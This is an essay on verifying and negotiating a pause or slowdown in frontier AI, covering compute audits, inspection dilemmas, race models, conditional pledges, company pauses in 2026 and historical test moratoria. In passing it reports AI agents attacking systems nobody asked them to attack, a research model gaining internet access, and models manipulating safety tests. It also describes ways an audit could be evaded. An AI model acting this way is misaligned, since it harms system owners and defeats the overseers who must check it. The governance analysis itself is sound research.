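Inspectors inside a data centre can count machines, examine the wiring and check that equipment is switched off, but they cannot see what a running machine is computing. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims any expertise, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen. A complete shutdown is therefore the easiest halt to check, but also the most expensive,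 because the same chips also run AI for ordinary users.

If data centres stay open, inspectors need records. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much computing power they use for AI research, safety research and customers. Outside auditors would check that the known machines had done the declared work and that the company had no hidden ones. A company could defeat these checks by mislabelling its work or hiding a cluster.

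*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a database that lists every job a company runs, with its chip-hours and details such as the user and the model. Dean and Larsen think a company determined to cheat could defeat basic records of this kind, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

An error of that size matters much more in a full halt than in a slowdown. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company at full speed uses 66 per cent of its computing power to make its AI more capable. Suppose it claims to have stopped but secretly uses 6 per cent. If quadrupling the computing power doubles the pace of research, as Gan assumes, its research still advances at about 30 per cent of full speed. If a slowdown allows the company 20 per cent and it uses 26, its research goes only 14 per cent faster than the agreed pace.

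On-chip mechanisms could make such records harder to fake. War on the Rocks describes hardware that would use cryptography to confirm how it had been used without revealing details of the training process. Plan A's chips would eventually also let either the United States or China halt the chips' computations at any time.

Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute if they adopted them today, but could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes involves installing special-purpose verification devices in data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides have verified. That centre could check the records confidentially, for example by repeating a random sample of the recorded jobs and reporting only whether the results matched. If 1 per cent of the jobs were forbidden, 300 random checks would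 have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, but no number of checks would find a job run on an undeclared machine.

Some of this technology is already in trials. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a developer's account of its own field, describes pilots and what a data centre might have to prove, for example, that it only runs finished models and does no training. The field is still small, and Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026) refers to "a small group of engineers".

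On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese, American and other researchers (Shih, Song et al., 2026). They ask how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. An inspector could check "nobody has trained a model in this building since March", for example, but "we have paused AI" is too vague. The paper treats verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure as complementary approaches. The researchers conclude that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies.

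### Research that needs few chips

Researchers can keep looking for better algorithms after large training runs have stopped. Lifland warns that this creates a "software overhang", a store of unused progress that could cause a sudden jump when training resumes. Others could also steal the unused algorithms in the meantime.

Better algorithms also make hidden clusters more dangerous, because a cluster too small to train a dangerous model when inspectors overlooked it may later be large enough to train one. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at a tenth of the computing power that a dangerous model would need today. If new algorithms halve that requirement every year, it will fall to the cap in about 40 months, or in about 20 if they halve it every six months.

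Scher and colleagues accept that future advances could weaken their agreement. Inspectors enforcing its ban on dangerous research would have to watch people as well as machines. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside laboratory staff and ask them about their research. It argues that a broad set of such simple methods would make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. That is plausible for a declared laboratory, but inspectors could not work in a laboratory that was kept secret from them.

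Interviews and whistleblowers need no new technology and can reveal a project that uses hardly any chips, but they are unpredictable. In the 1990s Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme from the United States for years. Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that it became known only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

### When inspection is a threat

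Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals so rarely avoid the expense of an arms race by agreeing to limits and letting each other check them. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, because a state can always prove that it is complying by opening its territory to enough inspectors.

Inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying with an agreement. A visit to a military base may confirm that it holds no forbidden weapons, but it may also show how to attack the base. Inspection must therefore reveal enough to deter the inspected state from cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

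A simplified example shows how these requirements can conflict. In Gan's payoffs, a joint halt is worth 2.5 to each country, and inspections deter a breakout if they have at least a 32 per cent chance of catching it in time. Suppose that opening a share x of a country's sites gives inspectors a chance x of catching a breakout, and that using what they learn to attack would be worth 1 + 4x to the inspecting country. That country will keep the agreement as long as x is no more than 37.5 per cent, so anything between 32 and 37.5 per cent will work. If the information is twice as useful, an attack is worth 1 + 8x, and the upper limit falls to about 19 per cent, so any level of inspection high enough to deter a breakout would also make an attack worthwhile.

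Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspection gives away nothing useful, the two sides can always make a deal, however tempting it is to cheat. With near-perfect monitoring, a state that discovers cheating can respond just as it would have without an agreement, so it loses nothing by agreeing. The argument is weaker for an AI halt, because a leader that has stopped its own research and needs months to restart it may well be worse off than if it had never agreed.

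They test the theory on three periods:

| Negotiation | Could rivals check from outside? | What inspections threatened to expose | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq's weapons programmes, 1990–2003 | No | Saddam's personal security | No deal |
| Large warships between the world wars | Yes | Inspections not needed | Treaties |
| Armies and air forces between the world wars | No | Weak British defences | No deal |
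| US–Soviet strategic weapons talks (SALT I) | Yes, by satellite | Inspections not needed | Deal |
| US–Soviet intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | No | Secrets of other weapons | No deal |
| The same missiles, 1985–87 | No | Little, after a redesign | Treaty |

The United States was trying to overthrow Iraq's government while demanding inspections. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning about his security. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive visits, which American officials took as a sign of guilt.

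Between the wars, Britain resisted inspections partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. Its navy minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". If inspections had revealed the shortage to France, France might have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

There is good evidence that leaders worried about what inspections would give away, especially in Iraq, where captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing the danger in private. It is harder to tell how often this danger prevents an agreement. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That shows how important these cases were, but not how much of the spending an agreement would have prevented if inspections had been safe. A government that dislikes an agreement for other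 reasons can also use spying as an excuse to reject it.

### Whether AI inspection escapes the problem

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification. They argue that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the ordinary economy, and that verification has worked under these conditions before. This may be true of a separate government project with its own enormous data centre, but it fits today's companies less well, since they use the same kinds of chips to serve customers and to develop new models. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) describes the general dilemma states face in trying to restrict a technology's military uses without losing its valuable civilian ones.

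Coe and Vaynman's reasoning implies that inspection is safer at sites owned by civilian firms and with no role in national security. Many AI data centres belong to such firms, but Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will also use AI for secret work. Negotiators could exempt military sites, as they did in the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. Inspectors in Iran could still watch the reactors and centrifuge plants, but an exempt data centre with enough chips could do the forbidden training itself.

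AI inspectors might also learn things that are unusually easy to use. Someone who learns how a missile works still has to build one, but a copied AI model is already trained. A list of data centres and their weaknesses would help a government that wanted to sabotage them. Under the deterrence proposals described earlier, rivals would be able to see and disrupt each other's projects, and that combination would make a country reluctant to let inspectors in.

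One way around this is to limit only what outsiders can already see. Large warships took years to build and were hard to hide, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Rivals could restrict the construction of very large data centres for the same reason. Coe and Vaynman mention a more drastic version, in which the powers between the wars would have banned all motor vehicles so that nobody had to tell military ones from civilian ones. Shutting every AI data centre would work the same way. Either ban would fail if the civilian uses were too valuable to give up.

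Another way is to give inspectors less information. The second round of missile talks succeeded partly because the United States devised a sensor for the gate of a missile factory. It showed whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked. The shared data centre proposed by Harack and colleagues could similarly check confidential AI records and report only whether they show a violation.

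Both countries would have to trust the equipment. A neutral inspectorate could help in principle, but its staff might be biased or include spies, as in Iraq. Rivals may do better to develop the tools together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear tests at each other's sites.

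The two governments have not got that far with AI. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the governments had agreed to continue talks and had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Such a system might help in a crisis, but each side would still decide what to report. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington also use the dialogue to prepare verification measures.

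### Compliance and capability

An inspector can confirm that a rival has stopped without learning how advanced its technology is. This matters because knowing a rival's capability can make a race more dangerous.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed this with a model in which teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. The team with the highest score wins, where the score is its capability minus its safety level. Suppose there are two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, and that a team gets 1 if it wins safely and nothing otherwise. Solving the model gives these risks:

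| What each team knows | Average risk of disaster |
| --- | --- |
| Neither team's capability | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows nothing has little to gain by reducing safety. If it lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 55 per cent, but its chance of winning safely falls slightly. A team that knows it is behind has more reason to take risks. If it is 0.2 behind and abandons safety, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2 and still win, so the risk is 80 per cent. If the gap is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

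Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) extended this work to races between countries. According to Gan, they mainly asked how the risk depends on uncertainty and on how decisive the race is. They found that revealing capabilities makes rivals more reckless if they discover that they are close, but may make them more careful if they discover that they are far apart.

If luck matters more than in the example above, information can lower the risk. Suppose every 0.12 of extra score adds ten percentage points to a team's chance of winning, and one team is 0.4 ahead in capability. If neither knows which team that is, both choose a safety level of 0.6, and the risk is 40 per cent. If both know, the leader chooses 0.73 and the follower 0.47. The leader wins more often, so the risk falls to 37 per cent.

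These models describe races in which nobody can agree to stop. In a joint halt, information about capability can be useful because it helps each side work out how quickly the other could break out. The same information becomes dangerous if the halt collapses and both sides discover they are almost equal in capability.

Plan A accepts that danger. It would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, so that no country could build a secret lead in ideas. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that publishing industry-wide measures of capability would give little away, because American and Chinese laboratories already understand them well. Publishing every new method would reveal far more. If the agreement then broke down, many evenly matched rivals would start racing again, fully aware of how close they were.

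## Promises to stop if others stop

Rivals in the AI race do not yet inspect one another, so each must rely mostly on the others' promises. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to stop is not credible on its own, so players need a way to make it binding.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling argued that players can make promises credible by giving up the freedom to break them. He imagined a kidnapper who would like to release his victim but fears that the victim will identify him. The victim would gladly promise to stay silent, but would have no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling's solution was for the victim to confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose it if the victim talked. The victim would then have a reason to stay silent, which would make the kidnapper more willing to release him.

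A penalty can do the same for a halt. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where the risk is 10 per cent if one player races and 15 per cent if both do, a joint halt is worth 1 to each player and racing alone is worth 1.7. Suppose a player loses 1 for racing while the other is halting. Racing alone is then worth 0.7, less than a joint halt, so the game becomes a stag hunt. Any penalty above 0.7 would be enough.

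The penalty should lapse if the rival races too. A player penalized for racing even when its rival raced would get −1.225 from joining the race and −1 from halting alone, so it would stay halted while its rival pulled ahead. A rival that had promised nothing could exploit this.

In a 1997 article on how leaders signal their intentions, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways of backing words with costs. A leader can tie hands by creating a penalty that applies only if the leader goes back on their word, such as humiliation in front of voters. Or a leader can sink costs by spending resources at the start, as a government does when it moves troops to a border. Fearon was writing about threats, but the distinction applies equally to promises.

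In the earlier example of costly reassurance, a sunk cost had to exceed 1.925 to be convincing, and even an honest player has to bear it. A penalty for breaking the promise only has to exceed 0.7, and an honest player never incurs it. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying their hands also makes war more likely.

However, tying hands works only if someone notices the breach. If a secret restart has a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the penalty must be above 7 instead of 0.7. A sunk cost avoids this problem, because the rival only needs to see the player incur it.

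### Pledges that wait for others

A conditional pledge binds those who make it only once enough others have joined. Suppose each of two players can sign a binding promise to halt once the other signs too. If both sign, each gets 1. If either refuses, neither is bound, so both race and each gets −0.225. A player can therefore only gain by signing, and neither has to trust the other as long as the promise is binding.

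American states have used this method in the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. Each member agrees to give its presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote, but only after states with a majority of all the electors have joined. An early member therefore doesn't have to give up its influence while the others carry on as before.

With more players, the pledge has to specify how many signatures it needs to take effect. Suppose there are three companies with payoffs like those above. If two signatures are enough, the third company can stay out and get 1.7 by racing alone. If all three must sign, a company that refuses gets −0.225, so each has a reason to join. But then a single company that would never stop can block the agreement.

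The bigger difficulty is knowing whether a rival has really stopped, since a halt may be invisible even when the signature is public. If a player stops because its rival has signed and the rival secretly continues, the player gets −1. If a rival who signs will really halt with probability h, signing honestly is worth h − (1 − h), which is better than racing only if h is at least 39 per cent.

Players can protect themselves by promising to stop only when they have proof that the others have stopped. But if they all do this, they may all wait forever without breaking a promise. Hassabis said at Davos that he would support a pause if everyone else would, and his statement has this weakness. A pledge needs to specify who must join, what they must stop doing, on what date, and who decides whether they have stopped.

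Schelling suggested dividing a promise into instalments. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does, each may be tempted to let the other pay first and then not pay. If they pay in small amounts, each can test the other's good faith while risking little. A company could similarly pause for six weeks and renew the pause if its rivals matched it. Neither side should know which instalment will be the last, because both would be tempted to cheat on it and, expecting that, would have less reason to pay the one before.

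### Company promises before the summer of 2026

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

Under this pledge, the company that is behind stops competing, which would help if the danger comes from rushing. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is close enough and whether it shares OpenAI's values. OpenAI has continued to compete with Anthropic and Google, and outsiders cannot show that it has broken the pledge.

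The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. Under the proposal, the pause would be public and verifiable and include all the key companies, and governments would impose it if the companies could not arrange it quickly. The letter did not bind its signatories. Elon Musk signed it and launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months later.

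In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have come too early for researchers to use the time well. The models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of later ones.

The most specific promises were in the companies' own safety policies. In September 2023 Anthropic committed to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. OpenAI adopted similar limits that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including one from China, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself.

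These promises depended on the danger, and at first they applied whatever rivals did. The companies later changed that:

- In October 2024 Anthropic added that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection.
- In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
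- In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of its rivals. According to *Time*, it would now delay development if it thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

A company that promises to be careful unless its rivals are reckless is promising little more than to do what already serves its interests in a stag hunt. The promise gives the company no new reason to halt, but it may still be informative, because it suggests that the company would rather halt with its rivals than race ahead alone. Since each company judges for itself whether a rival is reckless, one company's mistake could release the others from their promises too.

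### The calls and pauses of 2026

More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, at the end of July 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories asked for the means to check a promise to stop work, but did not make that promise themselves. This is a sensible first request if companies fail to stop mainly because they cannot see what the others are doing. Signing was a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, as Jacob Coxon did in September. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) reports that Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic with a warning about the race towards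 self-improving AI.

Amodei gave two reasons for his call a few days later. AI was doing more and more of the building of the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet in six to 12 months.

Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Its slowing down would depend on the other two, but Amodei did not say how much it would slow down if a particular set of rivals agreed.

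Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*, lists Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the supporters. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to many of the companies in the race, had dissented two days earlier. Public endorsements can constrain executives a little, since one who later opposes every slowdown may look insincere. But "slower" is so vague that almost any pace could satisfy it.

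OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September and resumed on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it explained that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The pause did not depend on rivals stopping too. It shows that a leading company can interrupt its most important work at short notice, at least for 11 days and after an incident of its own. It remains unclear whether a company would stop for much longer because of a danger that had not yet materialised.

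On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The delay, which did not follow an incident, was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, so that Anthropic could improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

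The forecasters at the AI Futures Project think it will make much less difference. They estimate from their model that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although they think this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. If the estimate is roughly right, the delay sacrifices so little that an insincere company could have made the same gesture.

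The delay may still have hurt Anthropic in other ways, for example if customers moved to a competitor with a newer model. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work. But investors do not seem to have expected a large loss. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading. This is weak evidence, since the essay contained other news and the shares had fallen the week before.

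Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. He wants a law requiring all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference gives some idea of how much longer he is willing to wait if rivals have to wait too.

| Waiting period | Lifland's estimate of the delay | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
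| 14 days | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60 days | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days to superintelligence |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model, so the two sets of estimates are not independent. Gould and Bostock explain that during the wait, researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Both sets of estimates assume that the rule stays in force as AI takes over more of the research, which is a much longer commitment than the experiment Amodei announced.

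Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50 and now thinks the offer is to slow to 85, but in his view the driver needs to stop.

The promises and pauses differ in whether they depended on rivals, whether outsiders could check them and what they cost:

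| Promise or action | Did it depend on rivals? | Could outsiders check it? | What did it cost? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Yes, on a safe rival being close to success | No, OpenAI judges the condition | Nothing unless OpenAI applies it |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Yes, on all key companies | It called for a verifiable pause, but none began | Little for those who signed |
| Company safety policies, from 2023 | Increasingly | Partly, since companies mostly assess their own models | Potentially a lot |
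| Employees' letter, July 2026 | It contained no promise to stop | Anyone could see the request | Little |
| Amodei's call, September 2026 | Yes, except for the evaluators | Evaluators could check a company, but nobody had defined the pace | Little until others agree |
| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | No | Mainly through OpenAI's own account | 11 days of its most advanced training |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | No | Mainly through Anthropic's own account | At least six weeks on one model |

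Companies' largest promises depend on conditions that nobody has met or that only the companies can judge, and the steps they have taken on their own have been brief. Neither this record nor the Davos remarks establishes which game the companies are playing.

### Choosing a condition that others can check

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something closer to a conditional pledge. Developers would commit to common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Models with lower perplexity are usually more capable.

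A numerical score is easier to check than a company's opinion of its own safety, but a developer can manipulate it. Larsen and colleagues suggest that someone could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and might therefore appear to be within the limit. Pachocki himself acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect advances made after pretraining.

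Dean and Larsen would instead limit the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, and have auditors check the figures. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration driven by AI improving itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, but that it should be used to negotiate something more durable.

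Wagman proposes that states agree in advance on warning signs that would require everyone to slow down or pause. These could include AI doing much more of its own research, attempts by models to manipulate safety tests, and unusual increases in computing power. Wagman, who used to chair Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, accepts that perfect verification is impossible. He wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that states are better off complying.

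Some of these signs would be much better triggers than others. A rival might spot a new data centre in satellite images, but only the developer would see its model cheating on a test. If only the developer who reports a warning sign has to stop, developers have a reason not to look for one. Requiring everyone to stop would reduce this problem, although a company might then report a false warning to hold back a rival that was about to overtake it.

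### What governments have put in writing

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later.

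None of these measures requires a company to slow down, but they could make a later promise to pause easier to check. An auditor who already knew a company's systems might notice if it broke the pause. The deadlines are public and apply to all six companies, so anyone can see who misses them. The accord gives some support to Amodei's belief in a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because employees and customers favour companies that adopt them. Amodei notes that the steps recommended in the accord are similar to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had committed to earlier that month, though in this case a government helped the practice spread.

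The United States and China have committed to less. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to discuss a slower pace at their September talks, but the governments agreed only to the continuing dialogue and incident alerts described earlier. After the Shenzhen meeting in November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's written account contained only the general call for human control already quoted. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, none of the written statements released after the talks included that agreement.

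Writing a promise down lets others identify a breach, though it does not enforce the promise. If two governments remember an oral agreement differently, each can accuse the other of breaking it or deny that it existed. Nothing made public from either meeting, written or oral, specified a limit on AI development.

Even a written promise may not constrain a leader much. Fearon argued in 1994 that democratic leaders suffer more politically at home for backing down than authoritarian leaders do. But in a 2011 study of past crises, the political scientists Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard found that leaders usually avoid unambiguous commitments and that voters care more about the policy itself than about whether it matches what the leader said earlier. Trump's shifting statements about AI risk fit this pattern, and Chinese leaders have good reason to notice them.

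### Antitrust law and the suspicion of a cartel

If competing companies agree to produce less, American antitrust law usually treats that as a conspiracy against their customers. On 18 September 2026, less than a week after Amodei's call, four paying users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that the users accuse the companies of breaking the law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown.

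Competition law creates a problem for conditional pledges because the clear terms, monitoring and penalties that make a promise to halt more credible also help a cartel enforce its agreements. A vague endorsement of caution is legally safer, partly because it doesn't commit anyone to anything.

Companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption, and the administration has called the bid "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two agencies that enforce antitrust law. Speaking for himself, Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry" to protect them from challengers. Hanley and Rao (2026),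 in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many would welcome guidance. For example, the Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which tells companies in advance whether the department intends to challenge a plan. Several experts thought courts could already distinguish real safety cooperation from a cartel. Another doubted that the law allows safety to be weighed against competition, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

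Companies can also slow down without an agreement. Anthropic made the decision to delay on its own, and American law generally allows competitors to lobby together for legislation. If Congress required every frontier company to observe a waiting period, the companies would not need to promise each other anything. The law would also supply the penalty that a promise needs to be credible. Legislation seems the best answer to the antitrust objection, but it requires a government that wants to slow the companies down.

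A promise to stop if others stop does not dispel the suspicion that incumbents want protection. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics such as the writer Cory Doctorow have raised this suspicion about the September call. Amodei gives it some support by promising that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A joint slowdown could also save the leading companies a great deal of money on research even if there were no danger, so their support for one is little evidence of their motives. A costly pause by one company alone would be better evidence.

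Whether a slowdown protects incumbents depends on its rules. Under a fixed ceiling on capability, smaller companies can catch up while the leaders wait. The leaders are more likely to stay ahead if every developer has to pay for expensive tests or slow down by the same percentage. A critic worried about competition therefore has reason to prefer a fixed ceiling. The leaders' self-interest also does not show that the danger is imaginary, since players in a stag hunt stop for selfish reasons too.

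### Rivals outside the pledge

A promise among American companies does not bind Chinese ones. Wagman points out that both sides face the same problem, because China would also have every reason to break an agreement if it believed American laboratories were secretly continuing. A law that restricts every American company could therefore repeat the earlier mistake of imposing a penalty even when the rival races.

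Lifland and colleagues reply that a slowdown in America would also slow China. Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models, and could steal American algorithms or the models themselves. If American companies advance more slowly, Chinese companies have less to copy. But this effect would shrink as China caught up, as in Gan's model. Amodei himself estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead.

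Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe, so the United States cannot gain enough time by slowing down only as far as its lead over China allows. He wants it to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international agreement. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

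In one kind of conditional promise, one side stops first and stays stopped only if the other side stops too. If America made this promise, it would be more convincing than an offer to stop once everyone else has, because China could see America give something up before deciding how to respond. The condition also limits what America can lose, provided that officials can tell in time that China is still racing. But a Chinese government that wanted to gain ground could prolong the talks while America was paused, so the offer would need a deadline.

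Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That promise applies whatever China does, but rivals cannot observe the belief it depends on.

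## Past halts among rivals

Governments, companies and scientists have agreed to stop dangerous work before, with very different results. None of them expected the technology to ruin everyone as soon as one player went too far, so their experience only partly tests the theory. But they did have to judge one another's promises, look for breaches and decide how to respond.

### The nuclear-test moratorium of 1958–61

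Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). Fallout reached people regardless of which country had set off the bomb. In 1954 an American test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The National Cancer Institute and the Centers for Disease Control tentatively concluded in 2001 that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

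That harm was shared, though it was far from a catastrophe, and governments worried about their reputations as well as public health. President Eisenhower told his advisers in 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers".

The Soviet Union announced at the end of March 1958 that it was stopping its nuclear tests. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out what a test ban would need. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (equivalent to 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the Soviet Union did too.

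All three countries hurried through some last tests in September and October. A week after treaty talks opened on 31 October, Eisenhower (1958) complained in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that the Soviet Union was still testing. The Soviet Union then stopped as well, although nobody had signed an agreement.

The testing halt lasted longer than the American promise behind it. In December 1959, Eisenhower declared in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the United States would be free to test again from the new year, but would announce any decision to do so first and continue its weapons research in the laboratory in the meantime. The Soviet government had publicly promised in August not to resume testing unless the Western powers did, and Khrushchev repeated the promise in January 1960. Neither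 superpower tested for another 20 months.

On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. It carried out more than 40 tests in two months. In an address published as the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), President Kennedy said that the Soviet Union had been preparing in secret for many months while its diplomats were still negotiating.

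Nobody can hide a large nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, so the United States detected the Soviet tests almost immediately. But it did not learn of the preparations in time to match them. It resumed underground testing within about two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere until the following April. This gave the Soviet Union a head start of almost eight months in atmospheric testing, which mattered most for large weapons.

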